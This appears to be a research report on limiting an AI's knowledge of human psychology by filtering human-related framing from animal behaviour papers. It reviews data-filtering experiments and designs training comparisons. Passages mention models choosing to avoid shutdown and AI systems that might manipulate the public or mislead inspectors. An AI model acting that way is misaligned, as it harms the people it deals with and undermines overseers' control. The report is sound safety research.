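*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes Centaur, a language model built to predict human behavior across many situations. It was further trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, and it could predict behavior even when the researchers changed the story around a task or moved to an entirely new kind of task. Its success doesn't prove that animal choices would be inadequate, but Centaur learned from far richer material than a file of nose pokes, which contains no human language or human data.

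### Data files and printed results

A language model trained on stripped papers would rarely see data like these. The article on CalMS21 gives the number of frames and the programs' scores, but the coordinates are in a separate repository. A ten-minute film yields 504,000 numbers, far too many to print in a journal. Choice records are smaller, but papers usually report them as averages, fitted models and statistical tests.

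Those summaries can teach more than the files do. A system has to compare thousands of nose pokes to learn from raw choices that rats forget the value of a neglected port. A results section can state this in one sentence, with words such as "forget" and "value" that apply equally well to people. It also names the groups that the experimenters compared, which the CalMS21 coordinates don't include.

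Some summaries describe people directly. A stripped version of the paper by Kasenberg and colleagues would still report that when people pressed one key more than about five times in a row and then switched, they were less likely to go straight back the longer the run had been. This would remain because it is a result, like the children's scores in the ape papers.

"Animal data" covers two kinds of material with different risks. Coordinates and lists of choices are nearly free of human psychology, but they are mostly absent from the text a developer would filter. The results that do appear in papers reflect human decisions about what to name and compare.

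For a narrow purpose, such as detecting whether a drug changes how mice move, a developer could train a system on coordinates and numbered categories and leave out the papers. The system could then report that the drug had halved the time mice spent in category 14, but a biologist would have to explain why that mattered.

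## What experiments on filtering training text show

No published experiment appears to have trained one AI on animal papers and another on the same papers without their framing. The closest evidence comes from researchers who removed other subjects from training text, such as medicine or the biology behind weapons, and tested what the trained model knew. They found that removing text can remove knowledge, sometimes almost completely. But they mostly used small models and technical subjects with their own vocabulary, which human psychology lacks.

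### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to teach language models biology but not medicine. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, which their models were too small to learn. The models trained on educational web pages and had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns.

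A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. Rathi and Radford filtered out medical text token by token because it often appears in small amounts. By their classifier's count, about 23 percent of the documents had no medical tokens, and in 37 percent, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The remaining 40 percent had some medical tokens, but no more than a tenth. A filter that works on whole documents has to either discard those documents or keep their medical text.

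Rathi and Radford labeled the tokens using the internal activity of a larger language model. A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits this activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to become active for one kind of content. Another AI model picked out the medical features from their descriptions, and about 600 remained after a quality check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. Rathi and Radford then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one, until no more qualified, so that it would cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not only its last word.

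This method took too much computation to run on the whole training set, so they used it to label a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on those labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or computer security. Its F1 score was 0.89 on web pages that weren't used to train it.

They then tried two ways of handling the labeled tokens. *Loss masking* leaves a medical token in the text but doesn't train the model to predict it. The model can still use the token to predict the words that follow, so it may learn something about medical terms from their surroundings. *Removal* replaces the token with a blank marker, which hides the word but makes the rest of the sentence harder to follow.

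The main measure was how well each model predicted the text of medical articles. Rathi and Radford expressed the damage as a slowdown in *compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into training:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, removing tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Discarding whole documents produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both methods worked better on larger models.

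The figure of 7,000 exaggerates the loss of knowledge. A model that wasn't trained to predict medical words will do badly on medical articles, even where guessing the next word takes no expertise. Rathi and Radford recognized that this measure favors masking, so they also gave the largest models multiple-choice exams. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. When the researchers asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with loss masking answered that the causes were bullying, peer pressure and social media. Its training text still included psychology, which the filter wasn't meant to remove.

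Models trained with token filtering did slightly worse on biology questions and no worse on other subjects. In a separate comparison of models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medical ability.

### How closely medicine resembles framing

Framing also appears in short phrases inside documents that a developer wants to keep. In the abstract of the 2004 cocaine paper, the words "as in humans" appear in a 25-word sentence that reports a result about rats. A document filter would have to discard the whole paper to remove that phrase, while a token filter could remove just the three words.

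The labels for framing could be less detailed than those for medicine. Rathi and Radford also trained classifiers on coarser labels, giving every token the label of its sentence or document, and the resulting filters were only a little less effective. Human coders can label sentences much faster than tokens, so coarser labels make the approach more practical for animal papers.

Another encouraging result is that the models learned biology but still failed medical exams. Biology is about as close to medicine as animal behavior is to human psychology, and knowing biology did not make up for the missing medical text. But a model with 1.8 billion parameters is tiny by current standards and probably poor at working out medicine from biology, so a larger one might do better.

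The comparison with framing fails because Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine explicitly left out psychology, mental illness, childcare, and animal behavior and cognition. Their filter was meant to keep both the facts about lonely teenagers and the results from lonely rats, so the experiment did not test how well a filter could separate them.

Separating statements about humans from the rest of an animal behavior paper would be harder than separating medicine from biology. A word such as "thrombus" is medical in almost any sentence, but words for human psychology, such as "want", "prefer" and "afraid", also appear in the results of rat experiments. A classifier for statements about humans would therefore also have to determine which species a sentence is about.

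The experiment also removed medicine from the entire training set, including pages solely about medicine, so it doesn't show how much the model would have learned from the medical remarks on biology pages alone. Learning medicine from those remarks would be a closer match to learning human psychology from the framing in animal papers.

A model can learn a surprising amount from short remarks. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned some basic French from French phrases quoted on a few of its English training pages. This is a reason to take small amounts of framing seriously and to worry about any text a filter misses.

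When Rathi and Radford switched some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could partly compensate by removing more text, but the model then learned everything else somewhat less well. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when they started it 40 percent of the way through training, so a developer who trained a system on full papers and switched to stripped ones near the end would lose most of the benefit.

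Rathi and Radford point out the most serious difference themselves. Their classifier looks for tokens that contain medical knowledge, but they want to remove tokens that improve the model's medical abilities. These are mostly the same tokens in medicine, but they may not be in animal papers, because a result about licking in rats can improve a model's predictions about people without containing any knowledge of them.

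### Discarding whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered whole documents from the training text of larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the main training documents. For the last part of the training text, a milder version used a classifier to keep some harmless documents that the blocklist alone would have removed.

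Models trained on filtered text did no better than chance on a test that scored each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. The effect of filtering was also fairly durable. When the researchers trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, filtering held up far better than training a normal model to suppress what it had learned about the subject.

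The researchers also found a flaw in the standard test of this knowledge. Each question has four possible answers, and always choosing the longest would get 46 percent right without any knowledge of biology. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. A test of what a system knows about people would need the same precaution, or a well-filtered system could answer questions correctly without having the knowledge being tested.

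An experiment at the AI company Anthropic had a weaker result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They call this a 33 percent reduction because the model's advantage over guessing, which would score 25 percent, fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on ordinary science, writing and programming did not drop significantly. The unfiltered model knew little about these weapons, so filtering could remove little knowledge.

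Chen and colleagues also compared several classifiers. The one that did best on test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96, was a bad filter. When they added it as a second check before removing a document, the trained model answered questions about weapons slightly better than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that the test documents, which an AI had written, were too different from real ones. A program can likewise agree closely with human coders about what counts as framing in animal papers and still fail as a filter, so the only way to be sure is to train a model on the filtered text and test it.

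A developer also has to decide how many neighboring subjects to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes two filters for removing biology from Wikipedia. The narrow one removed only text labeled as biology, 3.7 percent of the total. The strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science, because they were likely to contain some biology. A developer removing human psychology would face a similar choice about animal behavior papers, which are likely to contain some human psychology.

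When the researchers then retrained both models on biology, the strictly filtered one took 350 steps to relearn it and the other took 325, so the extra filtering slowed relearning only slightly. The speed of relearning doesn't show how much biology each model knew before retraining, which is what matters for leakage.

*DETER* (2026) proposes letting a model learn the unwanted subject but confining that knowledge to certain parameters, which the developer later removes. It reports that this can work better than filtering when the labels are imperfect, as labels for framing certainly would be.

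### Information that arrives after training

A filter controls what a model learns in training, but not what it reads afterward. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their filtered models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, which shows that they could still understand the facts they had lost through filtering.

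A system without a model of humans would have the same weakness, because its instructions, its inspectors' comments and perhaps the web pages it reads all contain a lot of information about people. A developer might spend months removing statements about humans from rat papers, and the system could still find a psychology textbook online as soon as it is deployed.

O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem with *circuit breaking*, additional training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Models trained this way did badly on the questions even when given the abstract. But no defense held up when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the text. Circuit breaking would also be hard to apply to human psychology, since a system that can't process text about what people want can't easily follow requests.

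More training on ordinary text can also restore a model's ability in a subject that was filtered out. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters trained on text without the programming language Rust. Only 17.6 percent of its Rust test programs compiled, meaning that a computer could translate them into working code, compared with 44.7 percent for an unfiltered model. Both models then read another 500 million tokens of unfiltered text, only a small part of which was Rust. Afterward, 37.4 percent of the filtered model's programs compiled, compared with 41.1 percent for the unfiltered model.

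The filtered model caught up after reading a small amount of Rust. At three points in its recovery, it had needed between 13 and 28 percent as many Rust tokens as the unfiltered model to predict Rust text with the same accuracy. Presumably it already knew a lot about programming from other languages and only had to learn the details of Rust.

This comparison is worrying for animal research. A system that has read thousands of papers on how rats, voles and apes learn, bond and compete may be like a programmer who knows every language except Rust. It may know little about people at the end of training but need only a few psychology articles to catch up, and a test given right after training would not show this. The effect could be much smaller for psychology, because Rust shares more with other programming languages than human life shares with a rat's.

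### Removing a subject with no clear edges

Text about AI resembles text about human psychology more closely than text about weapons biology does, because it is scattered through news, fiction and research, and much of it isn't technical. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether a language model behaves worse because its training text includes so much about badly behaved AIs. They used a blocklist to remove documents that discussed AI or described sinister non-human minds, including science fiction characters. The blocklist flagged 9.3 percent of the main training documents.

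The models then answered thousands of questions in which an AI must choose between two actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The unfiltered model chose the bad action 45 percent of the time on questions based on articles and 40 percent on questions based on textbooks. The filtered model did so 31 and 22 percent of the time. The removed text therefore influenced the model's choices, although each figure comes from a single trained model.

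The filtered model still often chose the bad action. Perhaps some text about AI got through the filter, or stories about ambitious people taught the model similar habits. Adding text worked better than filtering. When Tice and colleagues left the original text in and added stories and articles about AIs that behave well, about 1 percent of the training text, the bad choices fell to 9 and 6 percent. This approach doesn't suit a developer who wants to keep certain knowledge out of a model, because added text can change a model's habits but is a poor way to remove its knowledge.

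The experiment measured a model's tendencies, while leakage concerns what a model can predict. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text, but less well for general tendencies such as rudeness.

A system can learn a precise fact about human psychology, such as the proportion of cocaine users who become addicted, only from text that reports it. General patterns, such as people's dislike of losing things, are evident in almost anything people write. Deleting statements about humans from animal papers should therefore work best at keeping a system from learning statistics and diagnoses. It can keep a system from learning the general patterns only if the rest of the training text also reveals almost nothing about people.

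### Working out what is missing

A model may also be able to infer a fact that no document states. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model additional training on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without any of the distances in its prompt. The researchers presented this as a problem for censoring training text, because removing every explicit statement of a fact can leave hints scattered across many documents.

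The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the hidden pattern was complicated. But those models were from 2024 or earlier, and today's are far more capable. Later experiments have found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training text to explain examples of behavior they see later. An AI would be doing something similar if it applied a statement about rats and people to the results of a rat experiment, which is how the bridging argument about maternal care works.

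*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give 19th-century bird names. The model also began to act in other ways as if it were living in the 19th century. Borrowed vocabulary such as "compulsive-like" might have a similarly broad effect.

The training text for these models already included a lot about what they inferred. The first model's training text covered Paris, including its location and restaurants, so the model only had to identify the city from the distances. The other model's training text described the 19th century. A system trained on no text about people would have no such information about them to use.

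These experiments suggest that an AI can infer more about human psychology from papers stripped of statements about humans if it already knows something about people, though it also has less left to learn. An AI might learn the most when it knows enough about people to interpret the animal results but not so much that the results are redundant. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Deleting, masking or rewriting

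A developer can strip statements about humans from animal papers in three main ways. The sentence about the levers in the invented abstract is a good test of these methods, because it is mostly about rats but ends with the words "that psychologists use with human gamblers".

| Method | Effect on the sentence about the levers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Delete sentences | Removes it all, including the numbers of rats | Loses data, or keeps human remarks in mixed sentences |
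| Mask tokens | Blanks out the words about psychologists and gamblers | Leaves clues around the blanks |
| Rewrite with a language model | Produces a new sentence about rats and levers | Adds or changes information |

Deleting sentences is the simplest method, and anyone can check the result against the original. It works well on introductions, where whole sentences are about patients, but badly where one sentence contains both data and a remark about people, as can happen in methods sections. Deletion can also leave references to missing text. If an editor removes the sentence that describes the four levers, the next sentence still refers to how often rats chose "the lever with large, rare rewards", and readers won't know what levers it means.

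Even deleting the right text may not remove the knowledge. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes models trained with and without the text that supported particular facts. Removing that text lowered accuracy on those facts by only 3.7 percentage points with one collection of text and 3.2 with another. But the models knew few facts even with the full text, and the one trained on all of Wikipedia answered only 13.4 percent of the questions correctly, so these small drops don't show that deletion is useless.

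Deletion even improved answers to some questions. After the researchers removed text about Warsaw, a model was less likely to give Warsaw as the capital of another country. A system could similarly score higher on a psychology test after deletion just because it no longer recognized one of the wrong answers.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) has a better design for studying deletion. The researchers tested whether a model can learn a fact in English and then recall it in Persian. They removed Persian sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as a person and their birthplace. In a stricter version, they removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the person at all. As a control, they deleted other sentences at random, since a model might do worse simply because it was trained on less Persian.

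Any experiment on animal papers would need a control like this. English also plays the same role here as animal data does in the rest of this report, since a model can still learn a fact from it after a filter has removed the direct source.

Masking tokens is more precise than deletion and keeps the animal data in sentences that also mention humans, but the remaining words may reveal what is missing. "A version of a card game" still suggests that somebody plays cards. If the filter leaves one blank for each missing token, as Rathi and Radford's does, the system can also learn how long the missing passages are and where they usually appear in papers. Loss masking is riskier than removal for this purpose, because the words about humans remain in the input and the system learns to predict animal results from them.

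Rewriting produces the most readable text. A language model could change "compulsive-like choice" to "repeated choice of the same lever" and fix references to deleted text. But the language model has its own detailed representation of human psychology, and some of it may end up in the new version. For example, it may write that a mouse that stays near the walls felt unsafe.

A model rewriting a passage may also generalize the finding. It could turn "The solitary rats chose this lever on 61 percent of trials" into "isolation increases risky choice", which no longer names a species and adds framing that the original passage didn't have. Scientists often leave out the species too, as in the Alzheimer's titles, so a model trained on their papers has many examples to imitate.

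One experiment suggests that rewritten text can also teach a model about the subject it is supposed to hide. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers on dangerous biology so that the facts were wrong, then trained their filtered models on the result. They expected this to make the models more ignorant, but the models' scores on questions about dangerous biology often rose. The researchers suspect that the false papers familiarized the models with the subject enough to help them guess. Papers rewritten to hide human psychology could have a similar effect if they still resembled writing about that subject.

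The methods work better together. A developer could delete sentences that are entirely about people, remove tokens from mixed sentences, and replace borrowed vocabulary using a fixed list, so that "anxiety-like behavior" always becomes "time near the walls" in one test and "time in the closed arms" in another. Using a fixed list avoids the made-up details that a language model can add, but someone has to write the list and check it for each test. If the developer uses a language model, a simple program can compare the original with the rewrite and flag any changed number and any sentence that no longer names the species.

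## A training comparison that would measure the share due to framing

A developer with a set of stripped papers can directly measure how much human psychology is left in them by training models on different versions of the text and testing how well each model predicts human behavior. The simplest version of this experiment takes four training runs. Interpreting the results is harder, because there is more than one reasonable answer to how much of the leakage comes from framing.

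### Leakage as a difference between two losses

A language model gives a probability to each possible answer. Its *loss* on a test of human behavior is the average, over all the answers people gave, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that answer. A lower loss means better predictions. If a model gives every actual answer a probability of 37 percent, its loss is about 1. Leakage is then:

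leakage = loss after the base text − loss after the base text plus the animal papers

The base text is everything else the model reads. Suppose the animal papers come to 100 million words and a tenth of those are framing. All four models would read the same base text, plus the following:

| Run | Words from animal papers | Words of neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Base text alone | None | 100 million |
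| Full papers | 100 million | None |
| Stripped papers | 90 million | 10 million |
| Framing alone | 10 million | 90 million |

The neutral text keeps the runs equal in length, so no model does better just because it was trained on more English. Materials science papers would be a good choice because they have methods sections and statistics but hardly mention people or animals.

Statistics in the training text could affect the result. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) found that practice with numbers can help a model predict how people choose between gambles, or between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. If the neutral text had no numbers, a gain from arithmetic practice could be mistaken for a gain from learning about rat behavior.

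*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) reports that text used late in training contributes less than text used early, so the animal papers should be spread evenly through the base text in every run.

The framing-alone run will make framing look less informative than it is within a full paper, and this is hard to fix. A phrase such as "as in humans" means nothing when separated from the rat result it refers to, whereas a statistic about teenagers makes sense outside its paper.

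### An example in which framing and data overlap

All the figures in this example are invented. The four models have these losses on a test of human behavior:

- Base text alone: 1.000
- Full papers: 0.940
- Stripped papers: 0.970
- Framing alone: 0.955

Subtracting each loss from 1.000 gives a leakage of 0.060 for the full papers, 0.030 for the stripped papers and 0.045 for the framing. The full papers raise the typical probability the model assigns to the right answer from about 37 to 39 percent.

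Removing the framing from the papers halves the leakage, from 0.060 to 0.030, while training on the framing alone produces 0.045, three quarters of the original amount. These two leakages add up to 0.075, which is 0.015 more than the full papers produce, because the framing and the data partly teach the same things. For example, a paper's introduction might report that lonely people take more risks, and its results might show the same for lonely rats. A model that has learned this from one source gains little from the other.

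The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, divides the total between framing and the data. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that it gives each part its average marginal contribution. With two parts, that means averaging over both orders in which a developer could add them. Framing contributes 0.045 if it comes first and the remaining 0.030 if it comes after the data. The average is 0.0375, or 62.5 percent of the total of 0.060. The data account for the other 37.5 percent.

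### An example in which each needs the other

Now suppose that the stripped papers produce a leakage of only 0.005 and framing alone produces 0.020, but the full papers again produce 0.060. The full papers then teach three times as much as the framing alone and twelve times as much as the stripped papers. This could happen if the framing contains many bridging statements, which teach a model little about people unless it also trains on rat results they apply to.

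Here framing contributes 0.020 if it comes first and 0.055 if it comes second. The average is 0.0375, exactly as before.

| | Overlapping example | Complementary example |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from full papers | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Leakage from stripped papers | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| Leakage from framing alone | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| Reduction from stripping | 50% | 92% |
| Framing's Shapley share | 62.5% | 62.5% |

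Comparing a model trained on the full papers with one trained on the stripped papers shows a developer how much stripping would help. Stripping removes half the leakage in one example and almost all of it in the other, and the developer can judge from what remains whether the result is safe enough. The Shapley share doesn't measure this, since it is the same in both examples.

The Shapley share is the better measure of whether framing is the main source because it doesn't depend on which part a researcher adds first. It should still be reported with the other figures. In the complementary example, the effect depends on having both parts together, so it makes little sense to call framing the main source.

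The 92 percent could also change considerably with a different base text. If the base text already contains bridging statements, the stripped papers could produce much more than 0.005. Researchers should therefore repeat the four runs with a base text that includes general biology, since a developer who wants a system to understand animal papers will probably train it on biology too.

Framing can have negative leakage if it consists mostly of false extrapolations, and removing it from the papers will then increase leakage. This is plausible, since *Data Shapley in One Training Run* estimated that 16 percent of the text in one training run had made the model worse.

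### How many runs it would take

Two models trained on the same text rarely have exactly the same loss, because training involves chance. Suppose a run's loss typically varies by 0.005. The overlap of 0.015 in the first example comes from adding and subtracting all four losses, so its typical error is 0.005 × √4 = 0.010, and one set of four runs could easily fail to show it. Ten sets would reduce the error to about 0.003 but would require 40 training runs.

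Separating the kinds of framing would require training more models. *ShapleyLaw* (2026), which applies the method to models trained on several languages, notes that an exact calculation for K parts takes 2^K − 1 models. Justifying statements, extrapolations, human background facts and the stripped paper make four parts, so the calculation would take 15 models, plus one trained on the base text alone.

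*ShapleyLaw* uses a shortcut that tracks how much each part of the text lowers the loss at each step of a single training run. This might show which kind of framing teaches a model most when it is trained on the full papers. It can't replace the run with stripped papers, because a model trained without the framing may learn more from the data, as in the overlapping example.

### Choices, beliefs and persuasion

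The obvious test of human behavior is Psych-101, the collection of experiments used to train the Centaur model. Each record is a transcript, in ordinary English, of everything one participant saw and chose during a session. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* measures loss only on the participants' responses, so predicting the instructions does not improve a model's score.

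Centaur had a loss of 0.44 on participants it hadn't seen, compared with 0.58 for Llama, the general language model it is based on, and 0.56 for scientists' own models of the tasks. Llama was trained on an enormous amount of text about people, but it did slightly worse than these much simpler models, which the researchers had fitted to other participants' choices. Broad knowledge of people may therefore help less on this test than data from the tasks themselves.

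Psych-101 is mostly about learning and decisions, and its participants are mostly from Western countries. A larger successor, Psych-201, covers more topics and more kinds of people, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*). In one sample transcript, a person judging whether words exist in English decides that "seaplane" doesn't. A model has to predict mistakes like this one, which it can't do just by knowing the right answer.

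Animal data are most likely to help on the choice test, because many of the human tasks closely resemble tasks for rats. Stripping the statements about humans might therefore make little difference to the score. For example, a statistic about depressed patients, which a filter should remove, wouldn't help a model guess which of two slot machines someone will try next.

The second test would consist of questions about other people's beliefs. For example, an inspector checks a valve and leaves, and a technician then swaps its label with another valve's. Which valve will the inspector say is safe? Some questions should involve a rumor or a forged document, so that a model can't answer them all by remembering where someone last saw an object. Papers on apes and false belief could help with these questions even after their framing is stripped, because the experiment's design contains the relevant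 knowledge. Most rat papers would probably not help, with or without their framing.

For persuasion, researchers could use past experiments in which people read one of two messages and reported whether they had changed their minds. The model would predict which message changed more minds. Framing might matter most here, since it describes what worries people and what they hope for. Predicting the result is safer than having the model write messages and try them on volunteers, and it doesn't penalize a small model for writing badly.

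But a model can predict people's choices without being able to simulate them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) makes this criticism of Centaur, which can use a participant's earlier choices to predict the next one. On a card-sorting task outside its training data, Centaur predicted choices less well than a model built for the task. When it played the task itself, it stuck to old rules far more than people do. Centaur's developers had reported better results from letting it play. On one slot machine task, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. A manipulative system would often have to anticipate people it has never observed, so some questions should include no record of the person's earlier behavior.

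The results of the three tests should stay separate. Framing may well account for most of the leakage on persuasion and hardly any on beliefs, and an average would hide that. The belief test matters most for a system that submits designs to inspectors, while the persuasion test is more relevant to one that talks to the public.

None of these tests would detect that a model had learned how common gambling problems are. A short quiz on such facts could, but if all its answers came from the deleted sentences, it would only confirm that the deletion had worked.

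### A base text that already contains people

If the base text includes a large part of the internet, the four losses might be 0.580, 0.578, 0.579 and 0.579. Percentages calculated from such small differences are meaningless, and we can't use a result like this to draw conclusions about a system that has been kept from learning about people.

The base text should therefore contain as little about people as possible. But a model trained only on physics and chemistry may lack the vocabulary to answer a question about a forged document. If its answers improve after training on animal papers, it may have learned what "forged" or "choose" means and nothing about behavior.

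The comparison could include questions about something that isn't human, to check whether animal papers teach a model about human psychology in particular. Centaur's developers used a study in which participants predicted the moves of either a person or an artificial player in simple economic games. Centaur predicted the people's moves correctly 64 percent of the time and the artificial player's moves 35 percent of the time. If animal papers improved a model's predictions equally for both, they probably taught it about the games or the language. A larger improvement for people would be better evidence that the papers taught it about human psychology.

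### Models too small to show an effect

Whether the comparison takes four training runs or forty, it is affordable only with small models, which may fail the tests regardless of their training data. Rathi and Radford tried medical exams on models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters and found that even those trained on unfiltered data were too weak to show whether filtering had worked, so they measured these models' loss on medical text instead. The equivalent here would be the loss on written descriptions of human behavior, which is easier to measure but further from what a developer wants to know.

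Using only small models would also bias the comparison. A small model may be able to memorize a stated fact about humans but not to infer anything about people from a rat result. It would then show little leakage from stripped papers, making stripping look safer than it would be for a large model. Researchers should repeat the comparison at several model sizes. If leakage from the stripped papers rises from 0.005 to 0.010 to 0.020 as the models grow, the smallest model's figure would underestimate the leakage in a large one.

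The models also need a context window long enough for the test sessions. A Psych-101 session has a median length of 4,183 tokens and can run to more than 44,000. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that one model that could read only 4,096 tokens at a time lost about 40 percent of the choices.

It is also best to test each model right after its main training. Developers usually then train a model to be a helpful assistant, and Binz and colleagues found that this makes it worse at predicting people. The effect has grown in newer models. Assistant training also uses text about what people want, which would defeat the purpose of leaving people out of the base text.

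### The format of the questions

Oh and Gobet found that some models did worse than random guessing before any training on Psych-101. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.69 on choices between two described gambles. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters had a loss of 1.08, and a Llama model with 1 billion had a loss of 1.55.

A model can get such a score by giving probability to words that aren't among the options. Suppose it gives "left" 0.30, "right" 0.10 and other words 0.60, and the person chose left. Its loss on that choice is −ln 0.30, or 1.20. If researchers count only the two options, the probability of "left" becomes 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.29. The model predicted the person's choice fairly well, and most of its original loss came from failing to predict the answer format.

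This matters for the comparison because methods sections often describe animals pressing left or right levers. Stripped papers could lower the uncorrected loss just by teaching a model which words usually follow "press". Counting only the real options removes most of this effect.

Researchers could also teach all four models the format before the test. Transcripts of people would teach them about people too, so it would be safer to use transcripts of a simple program choosing at random, written in the same style.

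Even then, a good score might come from patterns in a person's earlier choices, such as always pressing the same key. Oh and Gobet tested for this in models they had trained on Psych-101. Removing the instructions reduced the models' advantage over guessing by only 16 percent on average, but replacing what the participants saw and earned with vague phrases such as "some points" made the models worse than guessing. Those models were evidently using the content of the experiments, but models trained on animal papers would need the same check.

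### A probe that learns the answers itself

A model may contain information about people that doesn't appear in its answers. Researchers can look for it by training a *probe*, a small program that uses the model's internal activity to answer questions about people. But the probe must be trained on examples of human behavior, so it may pick up the psychology from those examples rather than from the model.

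According to a comment under Christiano's 2021 post, *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, the test makes sense only if the probe doesn't already contain the facts it is meant to detect. If the fact were a secret number, researchers could change it, retrain the system and check whether the probe can find the new one. They can't do the same with human nature, because they have no data from a world in which people are different. They could give the probe very little training, but it might then be too weak to detect knowledge in the form the model holds it.

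The arithmetic experiment illustrates the problem. To get predictions from models that had learned only arithmetic, the researchers fitted a formula to 90 percent of the human choices and tested it on the other 10 percent. The models' internal activity was useful, but the researchers needed the human choices to determine how to use it.

Comparing four models helps because researchers can train the same probe on each with the same examples. Whatever the probe learns from the examples alone should lower all four losses, so it should largely cancel out when researchers subtract one loss from another. But with enough examples, the probe may learn so much that it hides real differences between the models.

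Oh and Gobet's results show how training can narrow the gap between models on the tasks it covers, although they trained small sets of parameters added to the models instead of probes. Before training on Psych-101, the larger of two Qwen3 models, ten times the size of the other, had a loss about 0.062 lower. After training, the gap was 0.014. On experiments that weren't in Psych-101, the gap shrank much less, from 0.118 to 0.104. A probe should therefore be trained on one set of tasks and tested on different ones.

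The questions also need care. Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell medical words from other words, and the probes did almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, even though the filtered models had failed their medical exams. Apparently, a model can detect that a subject is unfamiliar without having learned anything about it. To be evidence that a model has learned human psychology, a probe would therefore have to predict what people do, not just pick out sentences about them.

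Researchers could also measure how fast the models learn during the probe. They would give each of the four models increasing numbers of transcripts of human behavior and record how many it needs to reach a certain loss. Suppose the model trained on the base text needs 4,000 transcripts, the one trained on stripped papers 1,500 and the one trained on full papers 1,000. Stripped papers would then account for 2,500 of the 3,000-transcript reduction that full papers produce, even if all three models had scored the same before seeing any transcripts. For a system that will read its users' messages, learning quickly about people may matter more than its score when training ends.
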